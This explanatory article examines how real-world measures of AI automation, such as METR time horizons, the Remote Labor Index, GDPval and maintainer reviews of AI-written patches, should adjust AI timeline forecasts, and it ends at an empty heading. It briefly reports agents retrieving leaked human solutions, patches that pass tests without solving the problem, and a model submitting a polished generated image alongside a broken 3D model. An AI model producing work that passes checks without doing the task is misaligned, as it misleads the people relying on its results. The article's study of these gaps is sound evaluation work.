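# Real-world measures of AI automation as checks on AI timeline forecasts

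## What benchmark forecasts predict and how field evidence could change them

Forecasts of AI automation estimate when AI systems will take over some body of human work, such as programming, scientific research, or most jobs that people can do remotely. Many of the best-known forecasts start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so that researchers can compare each new model with earlier ones. Forecasters can then extrapolate the trend in scores collected over several years.

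Researchers also study AI's effects on real work, using workplace trials, employee surveys, companies' usage records and economic statistics. These field measures have often shown smaller effects than the benchmark trends seemed to imply. Forecasters disagree about whether this is a reason to expect automation later, and if so, how much later.

### The time horizon

Most benchmark scores are awkward to extrapolate, because they stop at 100%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed a different unit in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Kwa, West and colleagues. They timed people with relevant expertise on a range of software and research tasks, then ran AI models on the same tasks. For each model they fitted a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs:

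$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (T/H)^{\beta}}$$

Here *T* is the human working time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *H* is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes 80%, and it is always shorter.

As METR explains in a note on misreadings of the metric, a five-hour horizon refers to five hours of human labor that the model replaces, not to how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish much faster than people do.

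The latest figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The time horizon on METR's largely software tasks now doubles about every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. Doubling used to take longer, at roughly 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, according to *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025).

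METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis including uncertainty in the human task times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be off if stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, which remains untested.

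### From a trend to a date

To get a date, a forecaster needs a quantity to extend, called the anchor, and a milestone expressed in the same unit. If the anchor stands at *H*₀ today, doubles every *D* months, and must reach *H*\* for the milestone, then

$$\text{wait} = D \times \log_2\left(\frac{H^*}{H_0}\right)$$

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a short extrapolation of this kind. In January 2026 the leading model had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend of a little under two doublings a year implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra raised the forecast to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. Within weeks, a new model had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. The November measurement of 27 hours was close to the forecast, although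 METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

Choosing *H*\* is harder. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, which is reached when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to that. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because a new model had impressed him. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone moves the forecast about six months earlier. He had also shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months, and his median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028.

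The formula also assumes a constant doubling time, but many forecasters expect doublings to come faster as AI approaches human ability on tasks of any length. METR notes that in the AI Futures Project's model, changing only the parameter for this speed-up can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

Because of these two weaknesses, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other anchors, company revenue and coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers). All three anchors gave similar dates. As of August 2026, the three forecasters' median dates for the Automated Coder were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030.

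### The kinds of field measure

A field trial gives some workers or tasks access to AI, withholds it from others, and compares the results. A productivity survey asks workers how much faster or more valuable AI makes their work. Usage data come from companies' own records of what people hand to AI and how often it succeeds. Some tests use paid work, such as the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents projects that freelancers have already completed for clients. Economic statistics cover employment, wages and output across whole occupations or countries, so they are the least directly tied to any particular model.

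### The argument for later dates

The case for moving forecasts back on the strength of such evidence has four premises:

1. Given today's benchmark scores, AI should already have a large effect on real work.
2. The measured effect is small.
3. The difference exists because AI lacks some capability that real work requires.
4. That capability will arrive late, or at least later than the benchmark trend suggests.

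If all four hold, the milestone comes later than the benchmark forecast. Each has its critics.

Some doubts that benchmark scores ever implied a large effect come from METR's own staff. In its note on misreadings, METR warns that a given time horizon does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks. Some work needs a success rate of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile. The test tasks are also self-contained, while employees often rely on long familiarity with a codebase. Doubling the horizon does not double the automation, because the remaining failures tend to be more complex and take more human labor to fix. If this is right, a modest effect today is roughly what careful readers of benchmarks should have expected, so it gives little reason to change a forecast date.

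A forecaster who requires a one-year time horizon before calling coding automated has already allowed for a wide gap between test tasks and jobs. Discounting that forecast further because field results are weak counts the gap twice, unless the gap has turned out wider than the forecaster allowed for.

Other critics deny that the measured effect is small. They say that studies go out of date quickly, and that METR's trial in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI used tools from early 2025. The strongest recent evidence for their view is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report that METR would not be surprised by any figure from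 1.3 to 3 times, and that it attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. They calculate an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concluded that AI research is closer to full automation than he had thought and is approaching it faster. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. The estimate also covers only one AI company, whose staff may be better placed than anyone to use the tools.

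AI may also be capable enough already but not yet widely used, because firms take time to buy tools, retrain staff and reorganize work around them. Slow adoption is a serious alternative explanation for what economic statistics show, but a much weaker one for the results of tests that give work directly to a model, since no firm has to adopt anything. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes such a test at Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Epoch tried six models on its own work tasks, and none met its standard for employees, including the two that lead its index of general capability. Slow adoption cannot explain that result, although a pass-or-fail standard doesn't show how close the models came.

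The last premise, that the missing capability will arrive late, depends on how fast capabilities grow, and the evidence on that conflicts. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration mainly in metrics for programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and companies can therefore train models intensively. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

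Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, interprets OpenAI's data quite differently. He compares 80% horizons inside OpenAI and Google with those predicted from the same models' benchmark scores, and finds the predictions 33 and 41 times too long. He also says the gap is growing. How much this should concern forecasters depends on which part of the extrapolation it changes.

### Level, growth rate and ceiling

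Suppose that AI handles real tasks only 1/*k* as long as the benchmark tasks it can do, and that this ratio stays constant. The benchmark horizon must then reach *k* times the original target, and the formula becomes

$$\text{wait} = D \times \log_2\left(\frac{H^*}{H_0}\right) + D \times \log_2 k$$

The discount only adds log₂(*k*) doublings to the forecast. A fourfold discount adds two doublings, or about seven months at 3.6 months each. Even Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 add only 18 and 19 months if they hold steady. People who trust the trend can therefore accept very poor field results and barely change their forecast dates.

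The size of *k* depends on the success rate used for the comparison. OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of very roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours, which would delay the forecast by about a year. The gap is much wider at an 80% success rate. One plausible reason is that models fail many short tasks in a real company for reasons unrelated to the tasks' length, such as missing context.

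Multiplying the time horizon by a given factor is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take 30. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In one of Naam's comparisons, his central estimate of OpenAI's internal 80% horizon is about 12 minutes, which falls within the 2-to-30-minute range, while the benchmark trend gives 26.7 hours, 133 times as long. If difficulty follows the same pattern in company tasks as in METR's, AI could close part of that gap quickly.

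A slower growth rate delays the forecast more, because *D* multiplies the entire wait. The table starts from 27 hours in November 2026 and uses an illustrative target of a 50% horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. This target is easier to reach than the one-year horizon at 80% that Kokotajlo adopted.

| Assumption about real work | Doublings needed | Wait in months | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
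| Same as the benchmark trend | 6.2 | 22 | October 2028 |
| Constant fourfold discount | 8.2 | 30 | May 2029 |
| Constant 33-fold discount | 11.3 | 41 | April 2030 |
| No discount, doubling time of 7.2 months | 6.2 | 45 | August 2030 |
| Fourfold discount, doubling time of 7.2 months | 8.2 | 59 | October 2031 |

In this case, halving the speed of growth delays the forecast date more than a 33-fold discount does. It also doubles the delay from any discount, so the fourfold discount adds 14 months instead of 7.

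A widening gap means that the horizon on real work grows more slowly than the benchmark horizon. If benchmark horizons double every *D* months and the gap doubles every *G* months, the horizon on real work doubles every 1/(1/*D* − 1/*G*) months. With *D* at 3.6 and *G* at 12, that is 5.1 months, so every remaining doubling takes over 40% longer. Naam's claim that the gap is growing therefore matters more for dates than his headline ratios do, and it is also harder to establish. A single measurement can show a gap, but measuring its growth takes repeated measurements on comparable tasks, and his OpenAI comparison runs only from June to October.

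The remaining possibility is a ceiling, where progress on some part of the work levels off for good. Coding uplift is the simplest example. If people must keep doing a share *c* of a job at their old pace, AI cannot speed up the whole job by more than 1/*c*, however fast it does the rest. In their simplest model, Lifland and colleagues place the Automated Coder at a speed-up of about 20 times, so the human share has to fall to 5% or less. If that share stayed at 10%, the speed-up would never pass 10 times and the forecast would have no arrival date for the Automated Coder.

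Tasks that depend on judgment are the obvious candidates for a ceiling on AI performance. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A score of zero may reflect a ceiling, or models may not have reached the standard yet. Only flat results over several generations of models would favor a ceiling. So far the trend points away from one, since Kinniment and colleagues found models improving on hard-to-score tasks too. A lasting ceiling on some kind of work would affect only the milestones that include that work. An AI that never learned to choose a good research direction could still qualify as an Automated Coder, but it could not fully automate AI research.

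## Tests built from paid professional and freelance work

Several groups have built large tests from paid work, in which a model does the job and people usually judge the result. The two best known appeared in autumn 2025 and gave nearly opposite impressions of how well AI does such work. On the Remote Labor Index, the best AI agent matched a paid professional on 2.5% of projects. On OpenAI's GDPval, experts rated the best model's work at least as good as a professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Both figures have since risen a great deal but have not converged.

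### How these tests differ from academic benchmarks

Academic benchmarks mostly consist of questions that specialists write for the test, with short answers that a program can check. Paid-work tests are built from work that a professional did for a client or employer, and they include the accompanying material, such as instructions and source files. Few of these tasks have one right answer, so the usual measure of success is whether someone who knows the trade judges the AI's version to be as good as the human one.

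Each task also has a price, so researchers can weight results by money as well as count them. The Remote Labor Index uses the cost the freelancer reported for the work. GDPval estimates the price by multiplying the hours a task needs by the median hourly wage in that occupation.

An early example was SWE-Lancer, which Miserendino and colleagues at OpenAI released in February 2025 to test whether models could earn $1 million from freelance software engineering. Later tests covered many kinds of work besides software.

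### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built the index with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations. They drew mainly on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. Scale AI says they chose freelance work because each project comes with a clear brief, a price and a deliverable.

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) went through Upwork's 64 categories of work and dropped those that did not suit a standardized test. They excluded physical work, work whose results take months to appear (such as search-engine optimization), work that judges could not easily inspect in a web browser (such as back-end programming), and work that requires dealing with a client or a team. They then bought 550 past projects from 358 freelancers for an average of $41 each. After review, the final set has 240 projects in 23 categories,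 including a few dozen from other sources.

The projects took over 6,000 hours of work and cost about $144,000 in total, or no more than $24 an hour. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The mean is much higher, at 28.9 hours, because some projects took over 100. One client wants an engagement ring redrawn with a different cut of stone, as a 3D model with photorealistic images. Another wants a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a voiceover the client supplies.

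An AI agent receives the brief and the input files and works alone to produce a deliverable. Three evaluators then compare it with the professional's version and decide by majority vote whether it meets the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The Center still uses human evaluators because an AI judge it tried scored the newest models far too highly.

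The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is less reassuring when nearly every project fails. Two judges who each passed a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex.

Most of the early failures fell well short of acceptable work. Evaluators found 45.6% of deliverables to be of poor quality, 35.7% incomplete and 17.6% corrupted, with some deliverables in more than one group. One agent handed in eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes. In another project, a house's appearance changed from one 3D view to the next. The successful projects were mostly audio editing, logos and other images, written reports and interactive charts, and they tended to be cheap. Manus, the first agent to lead the rankings, completed six projects worth $1,720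 in total, or 2.5% of the projects but only 1.2% of their total value.

### The rise from 2.5% to 16%

The best score has risen more than sixfold since then, but the conditions of the test changed too.

| Published | Agent | Automation rate | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | Manus's own software, $30 per project |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | Improved in-house software, longer time limit |
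| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | Anthropic's Claude Cowork |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | OpenAI's Codex with additions, $50 per project |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | Anthropic's Claude Code with additions, $50 per project |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Anthropic's Claude Code with additions, $150 per project |

The first in-house setups probably held the models back. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, they had up to 24 hours, a graphics processor where needed and more than 30 professional applications, which they could operate through screenshots, clicks and typing. A second agent reviewed each draft as a demanding client would, and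 the original agent revised the work until the reviewer approved it or the budget ran out.

Most of the gain probably comes from the models rather than the test conditions. Opus 4.5 scored under 4% even with the improved software and the longer time limit. Fable 5 later scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 with the same software, though on three times the budget because its tokens cost more. Running an older model in the July setup would settle the question, but the leaderboard has no such result.

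Press reports give Fable 5's score as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had scored only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. Even if Fable 5 had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%. The Center reports 15.8%, which matches 38 successes out of 240, so evaluators presumably finished the set later.

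The difference is small compared with the sampling error. With 240 projects, a 95% interval runs from about 12% to 21% for Fable 5 and from about 1% to 5% for Manus. These intervals are wide but do not overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise. The leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, lists nothing newer than July. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest public models, have no score on it.

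The $150 budget cap is three-quarters of the median project's price, so an AI that succeeded would save the client little on many cheap projects. The saving would be large on a project at the mean price, which is over $600.

### GDPval

OpenAI used national statistics to choose the occupations covered by *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The company started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, it looked for the five occupations with the highest total wages among those that are mostly digital, meaning that at least 60% of their tasks are done on a computer. This produced 44 occupations, whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year.

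Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, modeled on work they had produced. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the expert's own deliverable. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a prospective client from a spreadsheet of prices. The average task takes a professional seven hours.

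Other experts from the same occupation read the request and rank two or more unlabeled deliverables, which takes over an hour per comparison. For the published scores, OpenAI used 220 of the tasks, ran each model three times on every task and had three people grade each result. The headline figure is the share of comparisons in which the model's work wins or ties. The blinding was imperfect because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name and OpenAI's models often used em dashes.

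Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the first results, with 47.6% wins or ties. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026 (60% wins and 14% ties). In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for that model, compared with 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

GDPval may have little room left to register progress. GPT-5.5 scored only 1.9 points above GPT-5.4, and the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro scored lower than both. The highest achievable score is unknown. For many tasks there may be almost no way to improve on the human deliverable, and experts often disagree about which of two deliverables is better. OpenAI found that its human graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. Forecasters can learn from GDPval that models overtook professionals on this kind of task in 2026 at the latest, but they can learn little from it about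 how fast models are improving now.

### Tests with messier surroundings

Mercor, a company that hires professionals to train and test AI, built APEX-Agents to be less tidy. Its 480 tasks, drawn from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, take experts about two hours on average. The agent must find what it needs in a file system that also holds duplicates, half-finished projects and other clients' papers. An AI grader then checks the answer against a list of facts it should contain.

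The best model scored 30% in February 2026. By September, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%, with a margin of 4.7 points. Mercor had revised the test in between, so the scores may not be comparable, but the revision alone is unlikely to explain such a large jump. Reviewers had used language models to make the original tasks harder, which may have made the tasks unlike ordinary office work in some way that later models learned to handle.

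Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the scoring rubric. Yet in the November trial that Hong describes, even these models' successors fell short of Epoch's standard for employees. A model can evidently meet most of a rubric's requirements without producing work that an employer would accept from staff.

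### Why GPT-5.5 scored 85% on one test and 6% on another

GPT-5.5 took both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, so differences between models cannot explain the contrast.

Much of the gap between GDPval and Remote Labor Index results probably comes from the kind of work each test covers. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, and its deliverables are typically documents, spreadsheets and slides. The Remote Labor Index was limited to projects that a judge could look at or listen to, so it contains a lot of animation, product design, architecture and audio. Language models are much better at GDPval's tasks. The index leaves out back-end programming, where they would also have done well.

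Many of the freelance projects also require graphical software. An agent can write a spreadsheet with a few lines of code, but to check a 3D model it has to open the file and look at it from several sides. GPT-5 originally scored 1.7% on the index when it used typed commands and 0.8% when it used a screen and mouse. In one July project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, alongside a malformed 3D model of the room. GDPval has a milder version of this problem. When OpenAI told GPT-5 to render its documents as images and inspect them, its win rate rose by five percentage points.

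The tests also define success differently. Graders on GDPval choose between deliverables without knowing which one is the AI's. Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index know the reference is the professional's, and must fail any work that a reasonable client would refuse. The second procedure is closer to how a client decides, but it leaves more room for prejudice against AI. No one has applied either procedure to the other test's tasks, so it is unknown how much the choice of procedure affects scores, though results from Epoch's own tasks suggest the effect could be large.

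Missing context, a common explanation for AI's weakness in real workplaces, explains little of the difference here because both tests supply everything needed for the task. Brand and Burnham suggested in February that AI scored low on the freelance projects partly because they are long, taking people 29 hours on average compared with seven for GDPval tasks. Results from July make that explanation doubtful.

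### Longer projects are not harder

Once three models were scoring well above zero, the Center for AI Safety sorted the projects by how long they had taken the professionals and compared success rates. Success rates were flat or rose slightly as projects got longer, whereas they would have fallen if the time-horizon account held.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to read a time horizon off the index. If a model succeeds on a share *p* of projects of length *T*, METR's curve, with slope β, implies a 50% horizon of

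$$H = T\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For Fable 5's success rate of 15.8% and the median project of 11.5 hours, the horizon *H* is a little over two hours if β is 1, 24 minutes if β is 0.5, and about two thousandths of a second if β is 0.1. *H* becomes meaningless as the slope β approaches zero. The Center reached the same conclusion because the model fit poorly, and it continues to report the automation rate instead.

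According to the Center, a project's length matters less than what it involves. Current models cannot transcribe a piece of music or playtest a real-time game, even though these tasks may not take a professional long. Some coding and digital art that would take a person hours takes the models minutes. Many of the long projects take people so much time because of fiddly details, which don't necessarily make the work hard for an AI.

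More uniform computer tasks show the opposite pattern. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, describes OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 office and administrative tasks with a median length of 1.6 hours. Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of them, and the test's developers found that performance dropped sharply as tasks got longer. The tasks mostly draw on the same skills, so a longer one mainly adds steps that can go wrong. Length may matter in the same way within each freelance trade, but the effect may be hidden when researchers pool 23 trades. Even Fable 5 has too few successes for anyone to check this trade by trade. The freelancers also reported their own hours, and errors in those reports would further weaken the measured relationship between task length and success.

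Whatever the cause, a time horizon measured on software tasks does not carry over to mixed remote work. METR's 12-hour horizon from early 2026 is slightly longer than the median project on the index. A simple reading would predict success on roughly half the projects, but the best score at that time was about 4%. Shortening the horizon by a constant factor would not fix the prediction, because it would still imply that success falls as projects get longer.

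The flat relationship doesn't clearly favor later dates, though. If long projects were always harder, the longest ones would be automated last. If success depends on particular skills, a model that learned to work properly in 3D software could start completing 10-hour and 100-hour projects at about the same time, and the automation rate could jump. But if models fail to learn a skill, they would keep failing even the short projects that need it. Forecasters who extrapolate the automation rate itself don't have to account for project length, but they have only a few data points.

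### How much of the economy paid tasks represent

Both tests are narrower than their names suggest. Completion times in the Remote Labor Index have about the same distribution as those in a random sample of Upwork jobs, but the index covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Upwork is itself a small and unusual part of remote work. Most remote workers are employees, who do not receive a complete brief with all the files attached.

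GDPval covers a broader range of occupations but tests each one narrowly. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software, personal data or communication with other people. They also gave every occupation the same number of tasks and did not choose tasks in proportion to the time people spend on each activity. A score of 85% therefore does not mean that AI can do 85% of the work in those occupations, let alone produce 85% of GDP. Most jobs also involve working out what to do, and models performed worse when OpenAI removed some of the context from its prompts.

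Brand and Burnham conclude that even a perfect score would not imply that AI could take over whole professions. They expect an effect more like that of coding agents on programmers, who now spend less time writing code and more time planning, delegating and checking. This is a strong argument against reading either score as a share of jobs, but a weaker one for forecasting late dates, because a model that could complete every project on the index would need fewer new abilities than today's models to do the rest of the job. Mazeika and colleagues similarly think that an AI that could do all current remote work, without having merely overfitted to the test, would probably have skills general enough to learn new jobs as they arose.

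Both tests leave out clients, colleagues and unclear instructions, which makes the work easier than it usually is. But the Remote Labor Index also leaves out much programming and favors visual work, so it could understate what AI can do in remote work as a whole. Its 16% could therefore be higher or lower than the share of remote work that AI could do today.

How much these tests matter depends on the milestone being forecast. A forecast for most remote work needs a broad sample of occupations, but a model's failure to animate an advertisement is nearly irrelevant to a forecast for the Automated Coder. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object in principle to choosing tasks by share of GDP. They argue that AI's impact is very uneven and that tests should concentrate on the fields where the best models will matter most, such as chip design, cybersecurity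 and AI research itself. They are promoting their own test, which has 206 tasks from such fields. Their reasoning is sound for forecasts of AI research, since AI could transform that work while most of the economy changed little, but their approach would be a poor way to choose tasks for a forecast about employment in general.

A fixed set of past projects also becomes outdated. Most of the freelance projects with known dates are from the five years before the index appeared, and the market has changed since. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting as AI use grew, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Clients who can get a logo from a chatbot may stop posting that job, while people move to work that AI cannot yet do. Clark asks what will happen to online employment when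 the automation rate reaches 80%, and bets that AI will acquire economically useful abilities faster than people can find new advantages over it. The index cannot settle that bet because its fixed projects don't show whether AI is also catching up with the work people have moved on to. Researchers would have to keep adding newly commissioned projects and report the scores on those separately.

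## Passing an automated test and producing work people accept

Human judges are slow and expensive, so most benchmarks rely on a program to decide whether an AI has succeeded. In software, the program tests whether the AI's code behaves correctly. The people responsible for a project also need code that others can read, that follows the project's conventions and that breaks nothing else.

The acceptance gap is the difference between the share of AI outputs that pass an automated test and the share that a responsible human would accept. If 60% of a model's code changes pass the tests but the project's developers would accept only 35%, the gap is 25 percentage points.

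The difference between passing a test and producing acceptable work matters to forecasters because METR's time horizon depends on automatic scoring. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR acknowledging that programs can score every task in its original set, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. If people would reject much of the work that passes, models' time horizons on acceptable work are shorter than the published ones.

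### Faulty tests and leaked answers

People can reject code that passes its tests even when the tests work as intended, because testing what code does cannot show whether anyone will be able to maintain it. Benchmark scores can also mislead when a test is wrong or a model has already seen the answer.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, are broken. The best pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some tests reject correct code because they require details missing from the instructions, while others check too little and pass incomplete code, so faulty tests can make a model look worse or better than it is.

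Leaked answers make models look better. In the experiment behind METR's August 2025 *Research Update*, the agent found the human developer's finished code online several times, and the researchers had to discard those runs. HCAST supplied most of METR's original time-horizon tasks, and Witkin notes that about a third of HCAST's tasks have public solutions that models may have seen in training.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects, had both faults. It was long one of the most widely used coding benchmarks, but OpenAI concluded that it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew that recommendation after the audit. Better tests and unseen problems would fix both faults, but passing would still not mean that a project would accept the code.

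### METR's first comparison

The August 2025 study is now mainly of historical interest, since it tested only Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model. METR wanted to understand why experienced developers in its trial had worked more slowly with AI, even though models could apparently complete hour-long tasks alone. The researchers took 18 tasks from two large open-source projects in the trial. The tasks had taken human developers an average of 1.3 hours each.

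The agent's code passed the human authors' tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR staff then read 15 of the submissions and judged that none was ready to merge into the project's official code.

Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, and a true acceptance rate of about half could still produce zero acceptances out of four. The faults are more informative than the acceptance count. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to make each of the four acceptable, about a third of the time the original work took. The estimate is rough, but it shows an agent could save labor even if maintainers accepted none of its code as submitted.

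### The 2026 study with real maintainers

In March 2026, METR published *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change). METR recruited four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts, from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025.

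The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each one. They could not run their projects' usual automatic checks, but they knew that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the review easier on the AI than usual.

Maintainers are inconsistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68% of these. METR divided all acceptance rates by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted received an adjusted score of 50%.

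After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. METR's figures imply that about 58% of patches passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. Leaked answers cannot easily explain the difference, because the tests and the maintainers judged the same patches, and maintainers would probably also have accepted original code that a model had memorized.

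METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. A small check of 27 problems supported this, as the researchers found only one where a failing patch deserved approval.

Maintainers could reject a patch for poor code quality, for breaking other code, or for not solving the problem. In the last case, the tests had missed a real error, so the 24 points reflect some faulty testing as well as failures to meet standards the tests were not meant to check.

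Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 passed more tests than 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted almost no more of its patches because much of its additional working code was poorly written. Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality. GPT-5 had 61 patches pass the tests, compared with 63 for Sonnet 4.5, but its code quality was substantially worse.

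### How large the gap is and whether it is growing

The size of the gap is well supported for these models and problems. It appears in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. It also remains when METR counts a patch as successful if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to acceptable. The human baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches, and METR's standard errors omit this uncertainty. But if the true baseline were 55%, near the bottom of a 95% interval, the gap would still be about 16 points.

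It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 20. When METR counted only models that led the field at their release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the pass rate. Five models released over about 15 months are too few to establish a trend.

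Even if the difference of 9.6 points a year is real, it does not show that passing patches were becoming less acceptable. The pass rate rose by roughly 28 points a year, judging by how many patches passed for each model, and adjusted acceptance averaged about 58% of the pass rate. If that proportion had stayed constant, acceptance would have risen by about 16 points a year, 12 fewer than the pass rate. A constant proportion would also account for most of the difference of 15.5 points a year that METR found without adjusting for the human baseline.

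METR also converted both sets of results into 50% time horizons.

| Model | Horizon based on tests | Horizon based on maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The tests overstate Sonnet 4.5's horizon about sevenfold and the other models' horizons by a factor of 2 to about 20, without a steady trend. The problems in SWE-bench Verified cover a narrow range of lengths, so these horizons are imprecise, and the comparison of growth rates is almost uninformative. According to METR, the doubling time under human review could be from 158 months longer to 2 months shorter than under the tests.

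A constant sevenfold discount would delay a forecast by only about 10 months, but a growing gap would make each remaining doubling take longer. METR's study is good evidence that some discount is needed but weak evidence that growth is slower. Even the sevenfold figure may not apply to current forecasts, because the human patches in the sample changed only about 17 lines of code on average, while today's models work on tasks that take people a day or more.

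### An AI judge that overrated newer models

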